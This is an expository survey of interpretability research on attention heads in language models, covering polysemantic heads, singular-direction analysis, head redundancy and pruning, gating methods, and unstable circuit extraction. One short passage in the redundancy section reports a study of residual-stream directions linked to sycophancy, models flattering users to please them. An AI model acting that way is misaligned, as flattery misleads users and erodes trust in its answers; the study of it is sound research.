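Luger and colleagues say that these boundary heads don't qualify as superposition, because each is interpretable on its own. An analyst could correctly describe each head by the distance at which it responds, then add the heads' outputs to explain the result. In the two-head solution to the skip-trigram task, by contrast, each head's value-output matrix suggests a false rule. The model also uses three heads to compute one quantity, whereas superposition packs many functions into a few heads.

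Describing each head separately still leaves out part of the mechanism here. Someone who studied only head 0 could correctly call it a detector of approaching line breaks, but could not explain how the model determines whether a ten-letter word will fit.

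## Heads that do several unrelated things

A boundary head in Claude 3.5 Haiku performs one part of a larger computation. Other heads take part in several unrelated computations. Researchers call these heads polysemantic, and heads with a single function monosemantic.

The usual way of naming heads tends to hide whether a head does several unrelated things or has one broad function. Researchers choose a task, find the heads whose ablation hurts the model's performance on it, and name each head after what it does there. But IOI sentences make up a minute share of a model's training text, so training is unlikely to dedicate a head to them. A name mover may do something unrelated on other text, or it may have one broad function that includes copying names. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small turned out to have a broad function, copy suppression, which includes its suppression of names.

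*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines attention heads that help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. These heads were much more sensitive to changes in position and part of speech in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. The smaller model's heads may therefore perform some lower-level operation that happens to help with disambiguation, rather than disambiguation itself.

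*Successor Heads* (2023) describes heads that promote the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". In passages where one such head was especially important, succession was its most common behavior. In a smaller but non-negligible share of cases, it promoted an acronym of earlier words or a number greater than an earlier one. The number behavior is closely related to succession, but acronyms have no obvious connection to either.

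### The line-width head

Gurnee and colleagues identified an early-layer head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps measure the width of a line. Luger and colleagues later looked at where this head attends across ordinary text and found two other behaviors.

| Behavior | Example | The head attends |
|---|---|---|
| Years | the tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776" | from "776" to "1" |
| Multi-token words | the tokenizer splits "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability" | from "ability" to "interpret" |
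| Newlines | text with line breaks | from one line break to an earlier one |

Few of the examples that Luger and colleagues examined fell outside these three groups. But the groups could still reflect a single behavior if the head's weights turn their different tokens into similar vectors. The researchers checked this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the pairs of tokens for which the head's output was largest and collected its query, key and output vectors. When plotted along the first few principal components, each set of vectors split into separate clusters for years, words and newlines. The researchers had assigned the pairs to behaviors by simple rules (for years, a three-digit number directly after a "1"), so the plots did not influence the grouping.

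Luger and colleagues use PCA to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. PCA shows only the directions with the most variation, and differences along those directions can have no effect on the attention score. Digits, word endings and line breaks also have very different embeddings, so some separation would be unsurprising in almost any head. A more direct test would be to construct three heads that each perform one behavior and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. Luger and colleagues propose this test but haven't done it.

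There is some evidence that the head's treatment of years is a separate behavior from its joining of word pieces. One could argue that the two are the same, leaving only two behaviors in total, since "1" and "776" are pieces of a year in the same way that "interpret" and "ability" are pieces of a word. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, and QK attribution on single examples suggested a rule that covers all of them, in which a key feature for the token "1" interacts with a query feature for the three digits that follow. But when Luger and colleagues tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't explain the cutoff, and a general mechanism for joining pieces ought to work for 1987 as well.

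The cutoff is also a reason to be cautious about explanations of this kind. There was no sign of it in the attention patterns or the attributions, even though this head is among the clearest polysemantic heads Luger and colleagues have found.

### The answer-selection head

Another head in Claude 3.5 Haiku got its label from multiple-choice questions, where Kamath and colleagues found that it attends to the option carrying a "correct answer" feature. But when Luger and colleagues looked at the examples that activated this head most strongly, none was a multiple-choice question. Its PCA plots showed one continuous cloud with no clusters.

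QK attribution suggested that the head had a broader function. In each case examined, the key had a feature marking some content as relevant, and the query had a feature indicating that the model was about to produce content with that mark. The head then copied the marked content. In a multiple-choice question, the mark was "correct answer". The other cases included a dialogue between two speakers and a function that classifies the sentiment of text.

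However, these cases use entirely different features. The query feature for multiple-choice questions is never active together with the key feature for sentiment, so the head might have many separate behaviors that merely follow the same template. To investigate, Luger and colleagues compared features after the head's key weights had transformed them:

$$\cos\big(W_K d_a,\; W_K d_c\big)$$

Here $d_a$ is the direction of the "correct answer" feature and $d_c$ is that of some other feature. The most similar features also marked relevant content. The directions of these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream, but the key weights map them close together. The query weights do the same to the features on the query side. For the years behavior of the line-width head, by contrast, the most closely related features were all about years.

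A key feature with direction $d$ affects the attention score only through $W_K d$. If two features have the same $W_K d$, every query gives them the same score, so the head cannot attend to one more than the other. To the extent that $W_K$ merges the different features that mark a token as relevant, the head has one function.

Luger and colleagues think this head is probably monosemantic, but they have looked at only a handful of cases and lack a description precise enough to test against every example. "Relevant content" is so broad that it is hard to say what would count as an exception.

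The same uncertainty affects translation models. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that several heads in the model EuroLLM 1.7B, including 18-6 and 18-14, serve different relations between words, in different languages and for different linguistic phenomena. It calls these heads "general-purpose" and suggests that their outputs have some component in common, since they help with several tasks. If so, the heads may have one function with many uses. But each head having several functions could also explain the improved performance on several tasks.

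### Polysemanticity without superposition

An MLP neuron computes one number, $a$, and writes it along one fixed direction, $w$. If the neuron is active for both poetry and dice, a later component that reads direction $r$ receives $a\,(r \cdot w)$ in both cases. This value shows how active the neuron was, but distinguishing poetry from dice requires the outputs of other neurons.

A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions. It could write one vector when it joins the pieces of a word and another, at right angles to the first, when it attends to an earlier line break. A later component whose weights point along the first vector would respond only to the word-joining, without help from any other head. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. They haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head, because its functions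 might also overlap with those of other heads.

A head's behaviors can also share one attention pattern without conflict. Each query position has its own attention weights, and a position can't hold both a three-digit number and a line break. The line-width head's behaviors start from different tokens, so they rarely compete for the same attention weights.

The contrast with neurons depends partly on how one defines superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* uses the term only when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. By that definition, neurons can be polysemantic without superposition too. Suppose there are two features with strengths $A$ and $B$, and two neurons with activations

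$$n_1 = 2A + B, \qquad n_2 = A + 2B$$

Both neurons respond to both features, but a later layer can recover each feature exactly, for example with $A = (2n_1 - n_2)/3$. There are as many neurons as features, so this isn't superposition if the term requires more features than neurons. Luger and colleagues would still call it superposition, because a later layer needs both neurons to identify either feature. Under either definition, a later layer can sometimes distinguish a head's functions using only that head's output, which it can't do with a single neuron.

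A head whose functions write in separate directions is still a sensible unit to study, as long as the explanation lists all of its functions. If the functions are also in superposition with those of other heads, even a complete list will not be enough.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

To find out how common polysemantic heads are, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. For each layer, they took the 64 numbers that each of the 12 heads produces before multiplying by $W_O$, joined them into one vector of 768 numbers, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. The direction of a feature $i$ then consists of 12 slices, $d_{i,1}$ to $d_{i,12}$, one for each head. They measured how much of the feature belongs to head $k$ by the relative length of its slice:

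$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

One of the researchers inspected each head's ten highest-scoring features and judged whether they were related. In 14 heads, all ten were closely related. In the other 130 heads, or 90%, the features seemed to belong to different functions, which is the basis for the estimate that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic.

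Kissane and colleagues checked one of these heads, 10.2, without using the autoencoders. Its features had suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the strings of characters at the end of web links. The researchers wrote artificial texts for each task and ablated the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Removing head 10.2 increased the loss most on both tasks. The comparison covers only one layer, but copying a digit and continuing a random string seem to be different functions.

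The number of heads counted as polysemantic depends a good deal on the annotator's categories. All ten features of head 5.10 tracked the topic of a text and promoted words related to it. The researchers counted the head as polysemantic because some of the topics were unrelated, though they acknowledged that one could call it a general context head. Eight other heads had only one or two features that didn't fit with the rest, and counting them as single-purpose would reduce the estimated share of polysemantic heads from 90% to 85%.

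Whether a head counts as polysemantic depends on how finely the annotator divides its features. The autoencoders have hundreds of induction features, each for a different token, such as "the next token is 'board', by induction". The annotator treated these as one function. If the annotator had separated them by token, as they separated head 5.10's features by topic, every induction head would count as polysemantic.

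The method could also miss polysemantic heads. Ten features are a small sample, so a head with one prominent function and several lesser ones might look monosemantic. The scores favor features that belong mainly to one head, so functions shared among heads are less likely to appear. Unrelated features also don't always mean that a head has several functions of its own. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* points out that a head that seems uninterpretable may be polysemantic or may perform one part of a computation spread over several heads. The survey is good evidence that few heads in GPT-2 small fit a single narrow description, but much weaker evidence of how many functions they have.

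Intervening on a head's attention gives firmer evidence. In a four-layer model without MLPs, researchers noticed that head 1.4 behaved as an induction head in one part of a prompt and attended to recent tokens in another. They wrote sets of code prompts for three of its behaviors. At the position where each behavior occurs, they forced the head to attend only to the start of the text and measured how often the model still ranked the correct token first.

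| Behavior of head 1.4 | Normal | Attention forced to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% |
| Attending to a line with deeper indentation | 100% | 4% |
| Attending to recent tokens | 100% | 80% |

The same intervention at other positions had little effect. The model therefore relies on this head for at least three patterns in code, although the experiment doesn't show how one set of weights produces them all.

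### Singular directions within a head

If a head has several functions, they might be in separate parts of its weights. Ahmad and colleagues looked for them in the singular directions of individual heads, training masks to keep only the directions that a task needs. In name mover head 9.6, they interpreted three directions of the QK matrix, which affect where the head attends.

| Direction | Gives high scores to | Values in IOI sentences | Mask value |
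|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the first token of the text | 20 to 25 times those of later tokens | 0.53 |
| 7 | names, as opposed to verbs | average of 3.5 for names and −4.4 for verbs | 0.64 |
| 28 | names, especially at first mention | 5.2 for the first "Kevin", 2.1 for the second, 0.5 for "the" | 0.97 |

Ahmad and colleagues interpret these as independent computations within one head. This seems doubtful for directions 7 and 28. The softmax receives only the sum of all the directions' contributions. To attend to names, a head has to score them higher than verbs and function words like "the". Direction 7 separates names from verbs, and direction 28 separates names from function words, so together they could be how the head finds a name. Direction 1 is a better candidate for a separate function, because it behaves the same way on every task.

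Results from another task also suggest that one function can occupy several directions. Given "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", the model should continue with a number greater than 14. For five of the directions that the mask fully preserved in head 9.1, the year's last two digits scored highest in 73% to 100% of prompts. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as redundancy.

Singular directions don't have to match functions at all. Consider a head that copies everything in a 64-dimensional subspace unchanged. Its singular values are all equal, so the choice of singular vectors is arbitrary, but the head has only one function. The opposite can happen too. Suppose a head writes $a$ when it reads $r_1$ and $b$ when it reads $r_2$:

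$$W_{OV} = a\,r_1^\top + b\,r_2^\top$$

Let $a$, $b$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ all have length 1, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ at right angles and $a \cdot b = 0.5$. The singular values are then about 1.22 and 0.71, and the two read directions are $(r_1 + r_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Each singular direction mixes the two functions equally, because singular vectors must be perpendicular and the functions' outputs are not.

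Ahmad and colleagues did intervene on some singular directions, but these were OV directions from several heads that affect gendered pronouns, not the three directions in head 9.6. In sentences like "So David is a really great friend, isn't", they replaced the strength of each direction with its average in sentences calling for the opposite pronoun. This switched 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Both figures reached 100% when they made the change five times as large. The directions can clearly control the pronoun, but the experiment changed directions in several heads together, so it can't show that any one head contains separate functions.

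For head 9.6, the evidence consists of the mask values and the responses to sample tokens. Ahmad and colleagues say they assume, without formal justification, that singular directions correspond to meaningful subroutines. A more convincing test would remove one direction and show that, on ordinary text, one of the head's behaviors disappears while the others remain.

Some functions may not divide into simpler parts. Luger and colleagues suggest that many functions in attention layers might need only two to six dimensions, but others might need nearly all of a head's dimensions. The answer-selection head may have a function of the second kind. Splitting such a head into directions would produce many fragments of one function, and keeping it whole would leave researchers with an object they have little experience describing.

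### Are induction heads single-purpose?

Critics of "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" objected online that its account of induction heads describes only what those heads do on certain text, and that the heads also do an unknown amount of other work. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, replied that most induction heads mainly perform induction. He considered previous-token heads an even clearer case, especially in larger models.

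Olah distinguished between a head that does several things and a head that someone has described badly. If a researcher labels a neuron as a detector of golden retrievers and later finds that it responds to floppy ears on several breeds, the label was wrong, but the neuron still has one function.

Much of what researchers have since learned about induction heads fits this distinction. Kissane and colleagues compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens. Head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that induction predicts, even when only one preceding token matched. Head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there with a single matching token, but more than 0.7 with longer matches. They also took real text with longer matches and replaced a token so that only one preceding token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head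 5.5's stayed at 0.43. The two heads perform different kinds of induction, but these results don't suggest that either has an unrelated function. Luger and colleagues likewise found heads that perform induction across languages, antonyms or family relationships, which broadens the definition of induction without adding a second function.

The survey of GPT-2 small also gives Olah some support. All ten top features for head 6.9 were induction features, and all ten for head 4.11 fit a previous-token head. Both heads are therefore among the minority that may be monosemantic.

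Olah's own evidence was informal and came from looking at how these heads behave on many random examples. He accepted that they might be slightly polysemantic, with one dominant function. He argued that this would be good enough for most circuit analysis, because a head's minor functions would interfere only mildly with an account of its main one. That is reasonable if the task being studied uses the main function. But if someone ablates the head and attributes all the damage to the loss of induction, they could be overlooking damage caused by the loss of its minor functions.

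Head 1.1 in the small model from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is a harder case. It is a previous-token head, but about 40% of its attention goes to other tokens. Part of that seems to come from the key part for punctuation and other boundaries, which is necessary at 16% of tokens and appears to make the head attend from a boundary token to itself. The model is very small, so it provides little evidence about Olah's claim for larger models. The 40% also doesn't directly measure the head's other functions, because the softmax makes a head distribute its full weight even where it has nothing useful to move.

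The debate lacks a measurement like the one McDougall and colleagues made for head 10.7. Such a measurement would show how much of an induction head's effect on ordinary text remains when the head performs only induction.

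## Redundant heads and the limits of removing one at a time

A head can contribute to a task even if the model performs just as well after someone ablates it. For example, the head might normally do half of a computation that another head could do alone. Ablating a single head shows only what the model loses while every other head is still in place.

### Three cases with two heads

Suppose a model's logit difference on some task is 4 when heads A and B are both intact, and 0 when an experimenter ablates both. The table shows three possible roles for A, assuming no other components compensate after an ablation.

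| Case | Score with only A | Score with only B | Loss from ablating A | Loss from ablating both | Shapley share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| The task needs both heads | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A does nothing | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Ablating head A alone gives a loss of 0 both when A is redundant and when it does nothing. When the task needs both heads, ablating each in turn gives two losses of 4, which add up to twice the total loss to be explained. Ablating both heads together gives a loss of 4 in every case, so it doesn't show how much each head contributes.

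The Shapley share comes from game theory, where it is a way to divide a joint payoff among players. One starts with every head ablated, restores them in random order, and averages how much the score rises when A comes back. If $v(S)$ is the score when only the heads in $S$ work, then for two heads

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(A) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(AB) - v(B)\big]$$

This does separate a redundant head from an idle one, but it gives A the same share whether either head alone is enough or the task needs both. A head's share can also be zero even when the head has an effect, because the two terms cancel if A raises the score by 2 when B is absent and lowers it by 2 when B is present. The calculation also takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets, so in practice one can only estimate the shares from a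 sample.

Another option is to ablate both heads and restore one. Together with ordinary ablation, this distinguishes all three cases in the table. It fails, however, if there are three heads and the task needs any two of them. Performance then stays the same whether one head is ablated in the intact model or restored after all three are ablated, just as it would for a head that does nothing. No test that changes one head in the intact model, or restores one in the fully ablated model, can always distinguish an idle head from a redundant one.

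Redundancy of this kind isn't limited to heads. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied directions in the residual stream of a Gemma-2 model that accompany sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Adding eight such directions to a neutral run was enough to produce 98% of the shift toward one form of flattery. Removing the same directions from flattering runs had less than 7% of the effect of zeroing the whole layer, so the model can flatter without them.

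*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* suggests another form of redundancy, in which an MLP relies on two heads but can work reasonably well with either one.

### What head pruning showed

In 2019, researchers began removing large numbers of heads, partly to make models smaller and faster. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) tested an English-to-French translation model and BERT, an early language model from Google. The translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The paper measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones.

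When Michel and colleagues zeroed the encoder's 96 heads one at a time, only 8 made a statistically significant difference, and in half of those cases the translations improved. But the other 88 could not all be deleted together without hurting quality. When the researchers removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, they could take out only about 20% before quality noticeably fell, compared with about 40% in BERT. Beyond these points, performance dropped sharply.

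The contrast is partly due to which heads they counted. The 20% includes the heads that attend from the decoder to the encoder's output, which are much harder to remove. Keeping only the best of these heads in the last layer lowered the BLEU score by 13.6 points, from 36. Heads that attend within the source sentence or within the translation were easier to remove, and the model still scored around 30 with only a fifth of either kind.

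Michel and colleagues also compared two ways to rank heads for removal. One ranked heads by the loss from ablating each one alone. The other ranked them by how sensitive the model's loss was to a tiny change in the strength of each head's output, ignoring the direction of the effect on each example. The second ranking was faster to compute and gave better results, so ablating heads one at a time wasn't the best way to choose which heads to remove.

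Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many heads at once. They multiplied the output of each of the 48 encoder heads in an English-to-Russian translation model by a gate, and trained the gates with a penalty on the number left open. Removing 38 heads lowered the model's score by only 0.15 BLEU points. On film subtitles, which are easier to translate, leaving only four heads lowered the score by 0.25 points.

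These figures show how many heads an encoder needs once it has adapted to losing the rest, not how many the original encoder used. Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights while they closed the gates, so the surviving heads could learn to do the work of the others. (They held the decoder's weights fixed to stop functions from moving there.) The experiment therefore can't show that most of the original heads did nothing, although its figures are often read that way. Preliminary tests suggested that pruning a trained model gives slightly better translations, by 0.2 to 0.6 points, than training one with few heads from the start.

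The order in which pruning removed heads is better evidence for treating heads as units. The last heads removed tended to have roles that Voita and colleagues had already identified, such as attending to a neighboring word or from a verb to its subject. With 17 heads left, every identified role still had at least one head. Several heads had originally shared the same grammatical role, so some of the pruned ones may well have been duplicates.

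#### Newer models

Large decoder-only models can also lose many attention layers with little change in average accuracy. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports that Llama-2 averaged 56% accuracy on eight datasets when intact, 56% with 12 attention layers removed and 50% with 16 removed. With 12 removed, accuracy still fell by up to 5 points on some datasets, but a 13-point gain on another kept the average up.

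Larger models seem to tolerate more pruning. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 20% pruning reduced the average score of Qwen3-32B from 72.1 to 71.1 and that of Qwen3-4B from 65.4 to 63.0. At 50% pruning, Qwen3-32B scored 66.5 and Qwen3-4B scored 47.6. Structured pruning can remove other parts of a network as well as heads, so these figures are only indirect evidence about heads.

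Grouped-query attention changes what one can usefully remove. *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) treats a key-value head and all the query heads that share it as one unit. The method scores these groups by how well the model predicts text without them, removes a batch, and scores the rest again. Ideally one would rescore after every removal, because each removal can change the importance of the remaining groups, but that takes too much compute. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that the usual importance scores aren't accurate enough to identify the most redundant heads reliably.

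Single heads can still matter a lot. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that removing one head in the first layer brought performance on math problems to nearly zero. Removing a different head from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. The second result needs some caution because the researchers picked the best head to remove after seeing the scores, and with hundreds of heads to choose from, removing some of them will improve scores on a small test by chance.

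*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model that suggests one reason why pruning often works. If a layer with $H$ heads has to detect $F$ hidden features, one can remove about $H - F$ heads without much loss. With eight heads and three features, for example, one can remove about five. The number of spare heads therefore depends on the task as well as on the model, so a head that looks spare on a test with three features may be necessary on a test with eight.

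### Heads that only look redundant

Language models often have many induction heads, but these may not all do the same thing. Kissane and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, head 5.5 responds to a single matching token, while head 5.1 usually needs a longer match.

They got the idea from their sparse autoencoder. Several of the features that belonged mostly to head 5.1 were active only when at least two tokens in a row had appeared before.

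The distinction is useful for prediction. If a text contains "of the river" and later another "the", a head that needs only one matching token will favor "river", although almost any noun could follow "the". If the text repeats "of the", the evidence for "river" is a little stronger, and a longer match can make it very strong. A model with both kinds of head can respond differently to weak and strong evidence of repetition.

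On a test made only of long repeated passages, heads 5.1 and 5.5 would attend to the same token, and ablating either one might do little harm, so a researcher could easily take them for duplicates. But head 5.1 could hardly replace head 5.5 on text where only one token matches. Whether two heads are redundant can therefore depend on the test text, and each head may have a clear role that a single dataset doesn't reveal.

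Kissane and colleagues measured attention here but didn't ablate the two heads separately and together at each match length, so their results show that the heads respond to different conditions, but not how much one could compensate for the other when both respond. This division of labor isn't universal, since earlier researchers had found two induction heads in a two-layer model that both responded to long matches.

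### Fitting gates to all heads at once

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, avoid single ablations by adjusting every head together. They multiply each head's output by a gate $G_h$ between 0 (fully removed) and 1 (unchanged). They freeze the model's own weights and train only the gates, minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_h \sigma^{-1}(G_h)$$

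The first term rewards gates that help the model produce the correct text $y$ after the prompt $x$. The second term applies a small push to every gate. In this term, $\sigma^{-1}$ increases with the gate's value and is clipped so that the push never dominates. Without the push, a gate could stay open just because closing it makes no difference.

The fitting has three steps:

1. Fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$ to get a common starting point.
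2. Continue from there with $\lambda > 0$, which pushes gates open. Call the result $G^+$.
3. Return to the starting point and continue with $\lambda < 0$, which pushes gates closed. Call the result $G^-$.

A head is facilitating if its gate stays open even under pressure to close (scored as $G^-$), and interfering if its gate stays closed even under pressure to open ($1 - G^+$). If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant ($G^+(1 - G^-)$).

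Nam and colleagues applied this to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each fit with ten random seeds. The table shows the share of heads with a facilitation score of at least 0.5, given as ranges across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
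| Math | 18–38% | 74–81% |

About 70% of heads seemed to matter for syntax in at least one run, but hardly any did in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head can help or interfere depending on which others are active. Math problems, which require the model to write out several steps of reasoning, depend on a larger group of heads that matter consistently across runs.

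In the two-head example, if either head is enough, the pressure to close gates will shut one of them, and small differences between runs can determine which. Head A then looks facilitating in some runs and irrelevant in others. If the task requires both heads, both gates should stay open in every run, while an idle head's gate should always close. Repeated fits can therefore reveal redundancy that a single ablation misses.

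However, some of the variation may come from the fitting. Gradient descent can stop at a poor solution, and a head must pass the threshold in all ten runs to count as consistent, but in only one to be counted at least once. To check that the scores predict the effects of ablation, Nam and colleagues started from the gates in $G^+$ and switched heads fully on or off in order of their scores. Removing facilitating heads made the correct text less likely, removing interfering heads made it more likely, and removing irrelevant heads changed little. This supports the scores within one configuration of gates, but doesn't show how much of the difference between configurations is noise.

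Groups of heads can have fairly distinct roles even if single heads don't. In another experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Nam and colleagues trained gates to preserve the model's ability to follow a written instruction while destroying its ability to infer the same task from examples, or the reverse. They then tested the gates on a task not used in training, turning singular nouns into plurals. Gates meant to preserve learning from examples reduced accuracy only from 98% to 92% when the prompt gave examples, but from 98% to zero when it gave an instruction. But gates meant to preserve instruction-following also reduced accuracy with an instruction, from 98% to 21%, so the two abilities evidently share some heads on this task.

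### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Ablating a whole class of heads avoids some of the problems of ablating one head, but the result can still be misleading if two classes overlap. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that such overlap had affected a prominent claim about induction heads.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →", for instance, it should answer "small". Many researchers had thought induction heads were mainly responsible for this ability. Another candidate was function-vector (FV) heads, whose outputs represent the task itself, such as "give the opposite". To find FV heads, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over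 intact prompts and measure how much more likely the correct answer becomes.

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, as both an induction head and a function-vector (FV) head. The top 2% of heads for each function did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores were related. In most models, the top FV heads scored around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for FV.

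They then mean-ablated the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of heads. Removing FV heads reduced accuracy on the example-based tasks the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did. The two effects converged as more heads were removed, partly because the two sets of heads increasingly overlapped.

To separate the effects, they repeated the experiment but spared any head that scored in the top 2% for the other function. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing FV heads still caused a large loss. Earlier studies had probably credited induction heads with effects that came from heads scoring high on both functions.

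The exclusion works like the experiment with heads A and B. Removing induction heads while sparing the top FV heads shows that the model doesn't need the induction heads as long as those FV heads are intact. The result would be the same if either class were enough alone, but the opposite experiment makes that unlikely, because the induction heads couldn't make up for the lost FV heads. Induction heads might still help when both classes are present, but apparently not enough to affect accuracy.

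The answer also depends on the measure. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, which shows how much the model gains from more context. On this measure, removing most heads other than induction heads appeared to improve in-context learning. The researchers attributed this to damage to ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for which context can help. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more than FV heads on this measure in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank in larger models. The two classes of head therefore seem to matter for different things, both called in-context learning.

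Training history may explain why the scores are related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and FV heads after about 16,000. Many FV heads started with high induction scores that later fell, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex FV function. They also consider whether these heads are polysemantic and perform both functions. The main evidence against this is that FV heads without high induction scores are important too.

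### Different circuits for the same computation

Automated methods for finding circuits also work by removal, and redundancy can make their results unstable. Suppose an algorithm tests one connection at a time and discards it if removing it barely changes the model's output. If either of two connections is enough to preserve the output, the algorithm can discard whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other. A slightly different set of texts could reverse the choice and produce a different circuit, even though the model did the same thing.

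*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw five words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, and had to copy the target as its next word. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control set that mixed the bands. They extracted three circuits per model for each of the five sets, 75 in total.

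The circuits seemed to show that the models process rare and common words differently. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits extracted with words from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, and two from different bands shared 36.6%. The difference is statistically reliable, but it is much smaller than the variation among circuits from the same band.

Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the connections common to all five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, adding the remaining connections from one band's circuit to this core raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 1 point. Connections specialized for rare or common words should have helped much less on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, connections found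 in at least three of the five conditions recovered practically all of the accuracy that the core lacked. The researchers use the term "phantom specialization" for this mismatch between how different the circuits look and how similarly they work.

They also checked that their methods could detect real specialization by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and recall a memorized answer after another. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components, and the circuit methods detected the difference. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave the same result as the copying task. The conclusion covers only connections between whole components, so the models could still treat rare words differently through features inside a head.

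The heads were more stable than the connections. The core shared by all conditions included every head that the researchers classified as an induction head in Pythia-1B, and seven of eight in Pythia-410M. When they kept all of each core component's outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, the core's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B rose by 85 points. Makou and colleagues treat this as a warning, because the more lenient test makes a circuit look more faithful than it is. But it also suggests that a list of components can be nearly sufficient even when no single list of connections is the right one.

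Their result also suggests that the sentence-specific circuits Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced in GPT-2 small and other models don't necessarily perform different computations. But the cases aren't identical, because changing the order of the names in an IOI sentence changes which position the model has to avoid, while replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying task unchanged. Settling the question would require testing whether a circuit traced on one kind of sentence also works on another.

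### Circuits that aren't specific to a task

A set of components can pass an ablation test for a task because the model needs those components for everything. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this on six tasks, including IOI, addition and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each example, they estimated the importance of every head and MLP. A task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% for at least half of 1,000 examples.

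Zeroing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing another task's circuit. With a second method of estimating importance, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits still did well by the usual standards. On a typical task, they covered 89% of the components important for a single example, and on most tasks zeroing them did more damage than zeroing a random set of the same size and type. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were far more specific to their tasks, with gaps of 29 and 27 points, but only about 4% of the neurons important for one example belonged to the task's circuit.

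The circuits depended more on the method than on the task. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The circuits that the first method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

These results are much stronger evidence about MLPs than about heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the first method's circuit components were MLPs. If zeroing the shared MLPs leaves a model unable to do any of the tasks, the gap will be close to zero even if the few heads in each circuit are specialized.

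The three shared heads in Llama-3.2-3B seem to have general roles. One gives 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, and the other two attend to whichever tokens are relevant to the task.

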